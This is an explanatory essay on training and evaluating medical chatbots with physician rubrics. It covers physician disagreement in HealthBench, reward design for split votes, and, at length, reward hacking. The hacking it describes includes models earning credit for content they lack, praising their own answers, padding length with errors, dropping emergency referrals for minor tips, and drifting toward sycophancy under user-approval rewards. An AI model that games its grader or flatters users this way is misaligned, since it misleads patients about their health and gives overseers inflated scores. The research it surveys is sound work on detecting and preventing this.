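The remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality between replies, even when every physician agrees about those differences. The split rate gives a rough way to separate the two. If pairs of verdicts differ 22.5% of the time, disagreement accounts for a variance of about 0.11 (half of 0.225) out of a total of 0.18. By that estimate, about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points are disagreement and about 20 are differences in quality that physicians agree on.

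Physicians can disagree for several reasons. If a reply tells someone with chest pain to "get checked today", one physician may count that as an emergency referral and another may not. A physician may react to a particular case because of a patient they once treated. The same physician might give a different verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can separate lasting differences of opinion from chance.

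### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but practically no more often when the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge. For 8,526 of the cases, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The odds of a split (the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement) were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was in medical knowledge, the split rate was 13.4% and the odds ratio was 1.01.

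A likely reason is that physicians can agree that an answer should admit the evidence is unsettled, but when facts about the patient are missing, each physician may imagine a different patient. One may picture the 55-year-old as a smoker with high cholesterol and pass a reply that encourages a statin, while another pictures a healthy runner and fails it.

Even so, the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. If missing information caused the whole difference and developers could supply all of that information, physicians would split in about 13% of these cases instead of about 19%. The true reduction may be smaller, because the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying.

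Developers could write two versions of a training question like the one about statins. One would include the facts needed to estimate the person's risk, so that every physician judges advice for the same patient. The other would leave these facts out, as real users do, and include a criterion that the reply should ask for them. A model trained only on complete questions would get no practice at noticing missing facts. The results give no reason to avoid questions with unsettled evidence, since physicians disagreed about them no more often than about ordinary ones.

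### Why agreement is not accuracy

Borgohain and Mariathas quote HealthBench's own agreement figures, which range from 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the AI judge, GPT-4.1. These are lower than the 77.5% of cases without a split, presumably because OpenAI calculated agreement differently. GPT-4.1 also had a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 averages two scores, one for recognizing criteria that a reply meets and one for recognizing criteria that it doesn't, and a perfect score is 1. It is more informative than simple agreement because physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would match them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

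*MeditronFO* (2026), a report on training open clinical models, tested another judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same verdicts. The model had a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against one another.

A judge that matches physicians this well can still make mistakes that matter. Suppose three physicians and a judge are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The judge then agrees with each physician on 68% of cases, as often as the physicians agree with each other. But a majority vote of the three physicians is right about 90% of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel out. The judge is used thousands of times in training, and if it repeats its mistakes, taking a majority vote of three of its answers still leaves it right only 80% of the time.

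Judges with similar levels of agreement can also differ a lot in strictness. Gemma-4-31B scored the open model gpt-oss-120b 6.9 points higher on HealthBench than GPT-4.1 did, and 11.6 points higher on HealthBench Hard. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared a GPT-5.1 judge with two groups of physicians. The judge's macro F1 was 0.779 against one group and 0.738 against the other, within the range of 0.706 to 0.837 that the two groups had against each other, depending on whose answers they judged. But the judge marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

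Developers can pick the wrong model as a judge if they rely on agreement with a single label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested five models as judges of toxic comments. The usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for more than one reasonable verdict. They propose letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. Otherwise, a physician who could accept either "met" or "not met" has to pick one, and the label doesn't show that the physician would also have accepted the other.

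### What training does with a split vote

Suppose 60% of physicians pass answer A, which encourages the 55-year-old to start a statin, and the other 40% pass only answer B, which suggests waiting. A developer has to turn these votes into rewards. The table gives results from the earlier formula for the ideal policy, assuming both answers are equally likely at the start and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Type of label | Reward for A | Reward for B | Times the trained model writes A for each B |
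|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 0 | about 22,000 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | about 7.4 |
| Consensus only | none | none | 1, as before training |

Training on the majority label teaches the model that A is as good as an answer every physician would pass. With few raters, the label also depends partly on which physicians happen to be asked. If the developer asked five physicians chosen at random from this population, a majority would fail A about a third of the time.

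An average keeps some information about the minority, but the model still writes A about 88% of the time, rather than the 60% that would match the physicians' split. An average of 0.6 can also mean either that physicians are divided over an answer or that they all find it slightly lacking. GRPO can remove the difference between average and majority labels. If half the answers in a group resemble A and half resemble B, dividing by the standard deviation gives the A answers an advantage of +1 and the B answers −1 under either label.

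A consensus filter drops questions that physicians disagree on, so the model keeps answering them as it did before. In HealthBench, such a filter would remove 28% of the cases with missing or ambiguous information and about 13% of the cases they were compared with, so the model would get less practice with incomplete questions. It would also remove many borderline replies, because physicians mostly agree on the clearly good and clearly bad ones.

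The filter is less thorough than it seems when there are few raters, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two. Two randomly chosen physicians would both pass answer A 36% of the time and both fail it 16% of the time, so the filter would keep this contested answer 52% of the time, with a label that looks unanimous.

### Facts, values and health systems

Some disagreements come from factual mistakes. If 40% of physicians fail an answer because they still use the 2018 statin thresholds, developers should check the 2026 guideline and correct those verdicts rather than average them. Other disagreements come from the instructions. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled the same 50 cases and agreed on 34. One matched the reference labels every time, while the other may have relied on preferred clinical practice instead of the strict definitions.

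Physicians can also agree on the facts and the instructions but weigh risks differently. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. The researchers built the cases to be divisive, so this result doesn't show how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice. They also tested 12 language models. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten on 82% of the dilemmas, and the models' answers varied no more on dilemmas that divided physicians than on the others. A popular model can therefore give nearly everyone the same advice in cases where patients might hear different advice from different doctors.

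Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, interviewed three psychiatrists to find out why they disagreed when rating AI replies. The psychiatrists had rated 360 replies to invented mental-health messages, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. For how clearly a reply stated the limits of AI, only about 9% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between replies. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies a 2 out of 5, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2.

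If two psychiatrists rate a reply 2 and 4, the average is 3, a rating neither of them gave. If adding a reminder raises the stricter rating from 2 to 5 and leaves the other at 4, the average rises to 4.5, and training would add the reminder to almost every reply. This would impose the stricter psychiatrist's rule, even though both ratings count equally.

A yes-or-no verdict on a specific criterion probably leaves less room for a personal standard than a five-point scale for a broad quality, which may explain why differences this large seem to conflict with the 2.4% in HealthBench. Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent the profession. Still, Jafari and colleagues found more disagreement about replies on suicide than on ADHD, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points. A consensus filter would therefore tend to remove questions on which a bad answer could lead to someone's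 death.

Physicians in different countries may disagree because each is right about their own health system. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and compared the results with plain translation. One conversation about chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and its translated criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 replies met that criterion, but 48 of them did once physicians had changed the number to Japan's 119.

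In conversations that needed no changes, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of the criteria that the researchers had reworded or adapted, compared with 7.3% of unchanged criteria when the judge graded them again. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so a developer who only wants to compare models might accept translated criteria. But a policy trained on them would lose reward for giving Japanese users the correct number. Averaging the two countries' rules would be useless, so the reward has to depend on where the user is.

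Hisada and colleagues also found contradictions within HealthBench's rubrics, which they blame on several physicians writing criteria without reconciling them. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advising someone to stop a medication. A reply that gave that advice would lose 3 points overall, a penalty no physician had chosen.

### Keeping the votes in the reward

Several recent methods use raters' individual votes instead of reducing them to one verdict. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for training on the share of raters who chose each label. If 60% of raters passed an answer, a judge model trained this way would learn to give it a 60% chance of passing. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) applies a similar idea to ambiguous decisions in mental health care. It uses an extended Bradley–Terry model to turn clinicians' divided ratings into a probability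 for each option, and these probabilities are intended for testing models.

*SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a model to match the distribution of raters' labels, giving priority to the items raters disagree on most. It improved results on recognizing emotions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both tasks the model only has to predict a label, whereas a chatbot has to write an answer.

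Other researchers have changed the reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a spread. It needs some rough quality labels as well as comparisons, because comparisons alone can't determine both numbers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, let an answer's rewards follow a distribution of any shape, so an answer that divides raters can have one peak at high rewards and another at low ones. The predicted distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more. Training with this reward model improved language models on general tasks, but they did not test it on medical ones.

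Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer even when physicians disagree, so a developer has to decide how to combine their ratings. If 60% of physicians rate answer A as 1 and the rest rate it 0, the developer could use the average, 0.6, or subtract half the standard deviation as a precaution. The standard deviation is 0.49, so A would get about 0.36, while an answer that every physician rated 0.6 would keep its 0.6. This penalty may be sensible for drug doses, but it could also teach a model to give bland answers to any contested question.

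Developers can also keep a separate reward for each group of raters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) discusses this as a remedy for a single reward's bias towards the majority, and describes a version that maximizes the reward of the worst-served group. Suppose one reply gets 0.9 from physicians who put safety first and 0.3 from those who care most about keeping the person talking, while another gets 0.55 from both. If the groups are the same size, the average favours the first reply, 0.6 to 0.55, but maximizing the lowest group's reward favours the second, 0.55 to 0.3.

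All these methods would preserve factual mistakes just as they would preserve differences in values. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything. Developers could also ask each physician who fails an answer whether the reason is a fact, a priority or local practice. They could then correct factual mistakes and apply local rules by country. Where physicians differ over priorities, developers could reward answers that explain the choice and ask what matters to the patient.

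## Higher scores without better answers

Even if physicians agreed on every criterion, a model could learn to score higher while its answers got no better or even got worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. With rubrics, it can happen because the judge gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. It can also happen when the judge makes no mistakes, because adding up points lets several small merits make up for one serious omission.

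### Credit for missing content

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much undeserved credit a model collects during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics. One run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge in Rubrics as Rewards. Another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge that costs much more to run. A reference panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

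Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,N_j\,J_j}{\sum_j w_j\,N_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$. $N_j$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous check, and $J_j$ is 1 if all three panel models mark it as unmet. If the newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and all three panel models mark 39 points' worth of them as unmet, the rate is 39%.

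The rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge, so a somewhat larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

The rate can also rise without hacking, because a judge that makes random mistakes will give a few false credits at every check, and these become a larger share of new credits once real progress slows. The scores are better evidence of hacking. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept climbing almost to the end, while the panel's score for the same answers peaked at 0.38 around step 250 and then fell to 0.36. HealthBench scores, which came from another judge, rose from 21.4 to 29.3 and then fell to 27.7. Under the strong judge, they reached 31.9 and stayed close to it.

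Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each of 53,447 false credits from their medical and science runs. They found three kinds of error, which the table illustrates with invented criteria for the statin question.

| What the judge did | Share of false credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion requires asking about blood pressure and cholesterol, and the answer asks only about blood pressure |
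| Treated something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires a warning to get prompt help for severe muscle pain, and the answer mentions only that statins can affect muscles |
| Accepted something related | 29.4% | The criterion requires an explanation of ten-year risk, and the answer explains lifetime risk |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to make fewer errors but still makes every kind. Developers could probably prevent many of the partial credits by splitting each compound criterion into separate ones.

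In a medical example from *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

To find out how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met it, leaving the general statements. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the judges upheld 93% and 95% of the credits, respectively. The judges therefore withdrew credit more often when required content was missing, but still gave it in most cases. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left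 enough behind to justify the credit, though this is unlikely to explain most cases. Training doesn't encourage a model to ask for the patient's location if the reward is the same whether or not it asks.

AI judges are also known to favor long answers, self-praise and sycophancy (agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy). In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a judge such biases. When they trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with an ordinary rubric reward, its score rose from 42.8 to 47.4. When they added a bonus for self-praise, the score instead fell from 42.8 to 36.1. A bonus for a particular layout did not cause this drop, perhaps because the model used that layout too rarely to learn to earn the bonus.

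Models can learn to praise their own answers without a planted bonus for doing so. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric even when its answers lacked the explanation the rubric required. The judge could still give these answers high scores. After 600 training steps, all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so GRPO could not learn from the rubric scores on those questions.

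### A strong judge can still reward worse answers

Removing the judge's errors would not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model they had trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubrics in hand, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

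| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the scale for factual correctness, 5 means one or two incorrect claims and 3 means three or four. The trained model's answers therefore contained roughly one more error each. They were also nearly three times as long, at 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. As a question's rubric score rose during training, the number of wrong claims tended to rise too, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The model apparently made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, but each mistake still matters to a patient who acts on it.

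Rubrics encourage longer answers because it is easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, including disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of credit the model earned for including things rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share for avoiding errors and other unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

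HealthBench's physicians wrote more penalties, so about 22.5% of the weight in its rubrics is for things a response should avoid. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations, factual correctness fell by 0.42 points instead of 0.85, and overall quality by 0.24 instead of 1.02. These smaller drops fit their explanation, but they didn't test it by training one model on balanced rubrics and another on unbalanced ones.

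The instructions to the panel also favoured the untrained model somewhat. The judges had to score an answer with a long list and several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That seems right for medicine, but judges with different instructions might have given more credit for completeness. No clinician compared the two models' answers.

### How minor tips can outweigh an emergency referral

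*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the usual additive formula, then tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which concern whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both.

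Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage, the figure most papers report, would have thought the training had worked. Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

One user in the test wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters, or around 1,800 words, and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Under the first, an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care. Under the second, the model must ask for the facts needed to tell whether this is an emergency, or give advice for each likely situation.

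An invented rubric for the same message shows how adding up points can favour the worse answer. A fever is much more dangerous in the first three months of life, so the rubric gives the most points for an emergency referral and for asking the baby's age:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent when to take the baby to emergency care | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Asks the baby's age | 5 | 5 | 5 |
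| Suggests offering extra fluids | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Suggests light clothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests keeping the room comfortable | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Suggests writing down each temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 18 |

Answer A scores 15/28, or 0.54, and Answer B scores 18/28, or 0.64, although B leaves out the referral, the one thing that might save the baby's life. In a GRPO group with both kinds of answer, the B answers would get higher advantages, so training would teach the model to leave out the referral, even though every score in the table is correct.

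Tips about fluids and clothing are easy to produce for almost any fever, while recognizing an emergency takes judgement that a small model often lacks. If both earn points, the model will learn to give the tips before it learns to recognize emergencies, whether or not it understands that the tips are less important.

The researchers found the same incentive in real rubrics before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by 1.1 points, about as much as deleting the key advice did.

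The additive formula isn't the only possible culprit, because the trained answers were also four times as long as the untrained ones. The researchers therefore changed one part of the training at a time. Each trained result in this table is an average over three runs:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary points, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
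| Ordinary points, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Ordinary points, with a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\beta=0.04$) | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole answer | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, which is surprising, because in the example above it would put Answer A well ahead. That run also gave duplicate and formatting criteria no weight, and it still scored answers by adding up points. The strong penalty prevented most of the damage but also most of the gain in coverage.

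The choice of judge affects the size of the fall much more than its direction. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different company, ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model, in 94% and 66% of the pairs they decided. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65), but it does worse on criteria about the right level of detail and complexity (0.45 against 0.57). The decline is probably real, but it may be smaller than 28 points.

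Changing how the reward combined the criteria, without rewriting any of them, recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. This is strong evidence that the additive formula does harm. But most of the loss is still unexplained, so Mahmoud and colleagues may also be right that rubrics include too little about what to avoid.

### Grouping the criteria

The researchers' own remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups before training starts. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

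$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{j\in G_k} m_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$G_k$ is a group, $W_k$ is its total points, and $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0. For the feverish baby, suppose the referral and the question about age form one group, worth 15 points, and the four tips form another, worth 13. Answer A completes the first group and still scores 15/28. Answer B completes only the tips, so it falls from 18/28 to 13/28, and GRPO would now favour A.

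ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. For the baby, the clause might apply to an answer that delays urgent care. With an ordinary penalty, the model could make up for the lost points by adding more tips.

ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, better than ordinary points on both. When told that the baby had a fever, the model trained with ProRubric wrote 5,277 characters and met both physicians' criteria. But its appropriateness score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model was cautious and left out much of what physicians wanted, but ProRubric has not solved the problem if its advice fits the user less well than the untrained model's.

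The baby example helps explain the gap. The reward still adds up the groups' points, so an answer with the referral, the question and all four tips gets 28/28, while Answer A gets 15/28. The model is therefore still rewarded for adding tips, which can make the referral harder to notice. ProRubric's medical answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

All-or-nothing groups also create a new problem, because the model gets no reward for the referral until it learns to ask about age. An answer with the referral and every tip, but no question about age, would earn 23/28 under ordinary points but only 13/28 with grouping, the same as Answer B, which has no referral. The researchers tried giving partial credit for each group, and it did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring (36.3), so the method's success doesn't seem to depend on requiring every item in a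 group.

The simplest alternative did equally well, reaching 36.7 without any groups. In this method, which Gunjal and colleagues had used as implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one score. ProRubric has a clearer advantage on science questions and lets a developer see which part of an answer failed. For medical advice, though, a developer could reasonably start with the single score.

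Two additions to ProRubric helped more. A criterion that the answer address what the user asked, stay in scope and suit the user raised appropriateness to 43.1 without reducing coverage, though this gain is less impressive than it looks because the criterion is close to what the test measures. ProRubric with a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model ($\beta=0.01$) reached an appropriateness of 48.0, with coverage of 30.5 and answers of about 4,900 characters.

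None of these matched plain imitation. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, without reinforcement learning. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness and was level with ProRubric on HealthBench overall, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5. Gunjal and colleagues had found imitation to be the weakest method, so the quality of the examples probably matters a lot. Still, using rubrics to choose among finished answers did no harm here, even though training hard against similar rubrics did.

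### Better judges and checks for missing content

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the decline in overall quality by more than half, from 2.26 points to 0.95 by GPT-5.4's ratings. The rest of the decline would probably remain even with a better judge, because it comes from what the rubrics leave out. A much better judge may not be available either. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on other answers, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of 80.2, within the panel members' range of 79.7 to 80.9. Some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

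Developers who can afford only a weak judge could still stop training before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then comparing the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In the weak-judge run, the difference was smallest at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked. The later decline could not be detected from the weak judge's own reward.

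Fan and Yoon try to stop the undeserved credit itself. Their judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required information or action, and whether the available evidence supports it. The answer earns only as much credit as its weakest score allows:

$$\text{credit}=\min(\text{satisfied},\ \text{present},\ \text{supported})$$

If the judge gives the stent answer 1 for satisfying the criterion about location but 0 for containing the question, the credit is 0. The same judge produces all three scores, so a judge that mistakenly detects the question could get both wrong. As a separate check, a small model answers multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer. If that answer leaves out the facts, the small model should fail.

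MetaRubric also revises unclear criteria during training, for instance by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a change only if the judge then agrees better with a panel of stronger models and a separate review finds that the requirement has kept its meaning. Almost half of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria changed at least once.

The gains were modest. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. A different version of GRPO, without MetaRubric's additions, reached 13.3. Removing the evidence checks from MetaRubric lowered its score by 1.2 points, but Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks. Their deletion test is more convincing than their HealthBench results.

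Others have suggested measures that take less effort. *OPD Before RL* has a judge quote the supporting lines before it gives credit, which should make it less likely to reward self-praise in an answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing faulty rubrics before training begins. The quoting rule seems the easiest to adopt, but it can't correct a faulty rubric, such as one that gives 13 points for tips about a fever.

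### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI tackles long answers by adjusting the test scores. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, the company explains that long answers can raise scores without being more useful. It ran several of its models at different levels of wordiness to estimate how much length alone adds. It then used the result to adjust each score:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=s-p\,\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

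Here $s$ is the score out of 100, $L$ is the answer's length in characters, and $p$ is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard. A HealthBench Professional answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points. An answer shorter than 2,000 characters gains points.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. GPT-5.1 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on HealthBench, 64.2 against 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 50.9 and GPT-5 scored 57.7.

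The Korean company NAVER trained a 31-billion-parameter medical model partly on rubrics. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the model a score of 41.87 on HealthBench Hard without extended reasoning, the highest in its comparison. None of the compared scores are adjusted for length, so longer answers may account for part of the lead.

The penalty rate can determine whether a gain remains after adjusting for length. *MeditronFO* reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model raised its HealthBench score by 10.0 points, or 4.6 after an adjustment of 1.47 points per 500 characters, OpenAI's rate for the professional test. The answers had grown by about 1,800 characters, so the gain would disappear at OpenAI's HealthBench rate of 2.99. OpenAI worked out that rate with its own models, so it may not suit this one, but a developer can't be confident of a gain that depends on the choice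 of rate.

A fixed penalty rate also treats useful detail and padding alike. Two extra sentences about when to take a baby to hospital lose as many points as two about room temperature. Developers can then adjust the length of answers to suit the penalty. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents that answers clinicians' questions, found that its answers scored worse below 2,000 characters, and that above 5,000 the penalty outweighed the extra rubric points. It set a target of 2,000–3,000 characters and cut the average from 4,383 to 2,789. It sensibly gave instructions to remove filler but never drug doses or warning signs. Without such an instruction, training against the penalty might teach a model to cut whatever earns the fewest points per character.

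Length adjustment is more useful for comparing models than for fixing a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. A model could therefore still score well on a length-adjusted test by replacing an important warning with several brief tips.

### What happens in larger models

The main evidence for both problems comes from small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and AI judges did nearly all of the marking. Mahmoud and colleagues' results at 32 billion parameters suggest that larger models also receive undeserved credit, though they used the weak judge for that test. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites a result from ConRub-Med in which training a 32-billion-parameter model on rubrics raised its HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its score on a hard medical exam from 22.4 to 17.6. NAVER avoided such a loss by training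 separate models for exam questions and consultations and then combining what they had learned.

Clinicians have checked a few of these trained models. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter model on heart questions. A clinician who had no part in the training rated 61% of its answers clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The low rate of unsafe answers is reassuring, but these ratings don't show whether the untrained model would have done better.

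Nobody has published a similar before-and-after comparison for the leading commercial models, but the available results don't suggest a collapse. On HealthBench Consensus, the source of the appropriateness criteria, OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 scored between 94.7 and 96.4 before adjustment. GPT-5.1 scored 95.8 even though its answers were the longest. OpenAI uses a different judge, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the small model's 26.0, but a failure that large would still be easy to see. The physicians' preference for GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's comparison is also evidence against a collapse.

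Milder versions of the problem could still be present. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations about health and other topics in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per response. Mahmoud and colleagues' small model also made more claims after training, without the improvement in accuracy to offset them. A benchmark that mostly rewards completeness would give both models higher scores for the extra claims.

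## User approval and false health claims

Physicians who rate a chatbot's answers may miss medical errors, but they have the training to spot them. Companies also collect ratings from people who ask chatbots about their health, most of whom lack that training. These ratings are cheap and plentiful, and they probably show fairly well whether an answer was clear or annoying. They are a much weaker guide to whether it was true, partly because people like answers that confirm what they already believe.

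### How a thumbs-up becomes a reward

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI looks at these clicks when it tests a new version on a small number of users, and has also used them in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

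A made-up example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose the 55-year-old is convinced that statins are useless, and the model writes one answer that corrects this and another that agrees. The main reward signal gives the correction 0.8 and the agreement 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If clicks count for a tenth of the total, the correction scores higher, 0.77 to 0.54. If they count for half, the agreement scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The agreement scores higher whenever clicks count for more than about 43%, even if nobody at the company intended to reward flattery.

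### How lay readers rate inaccurate answers

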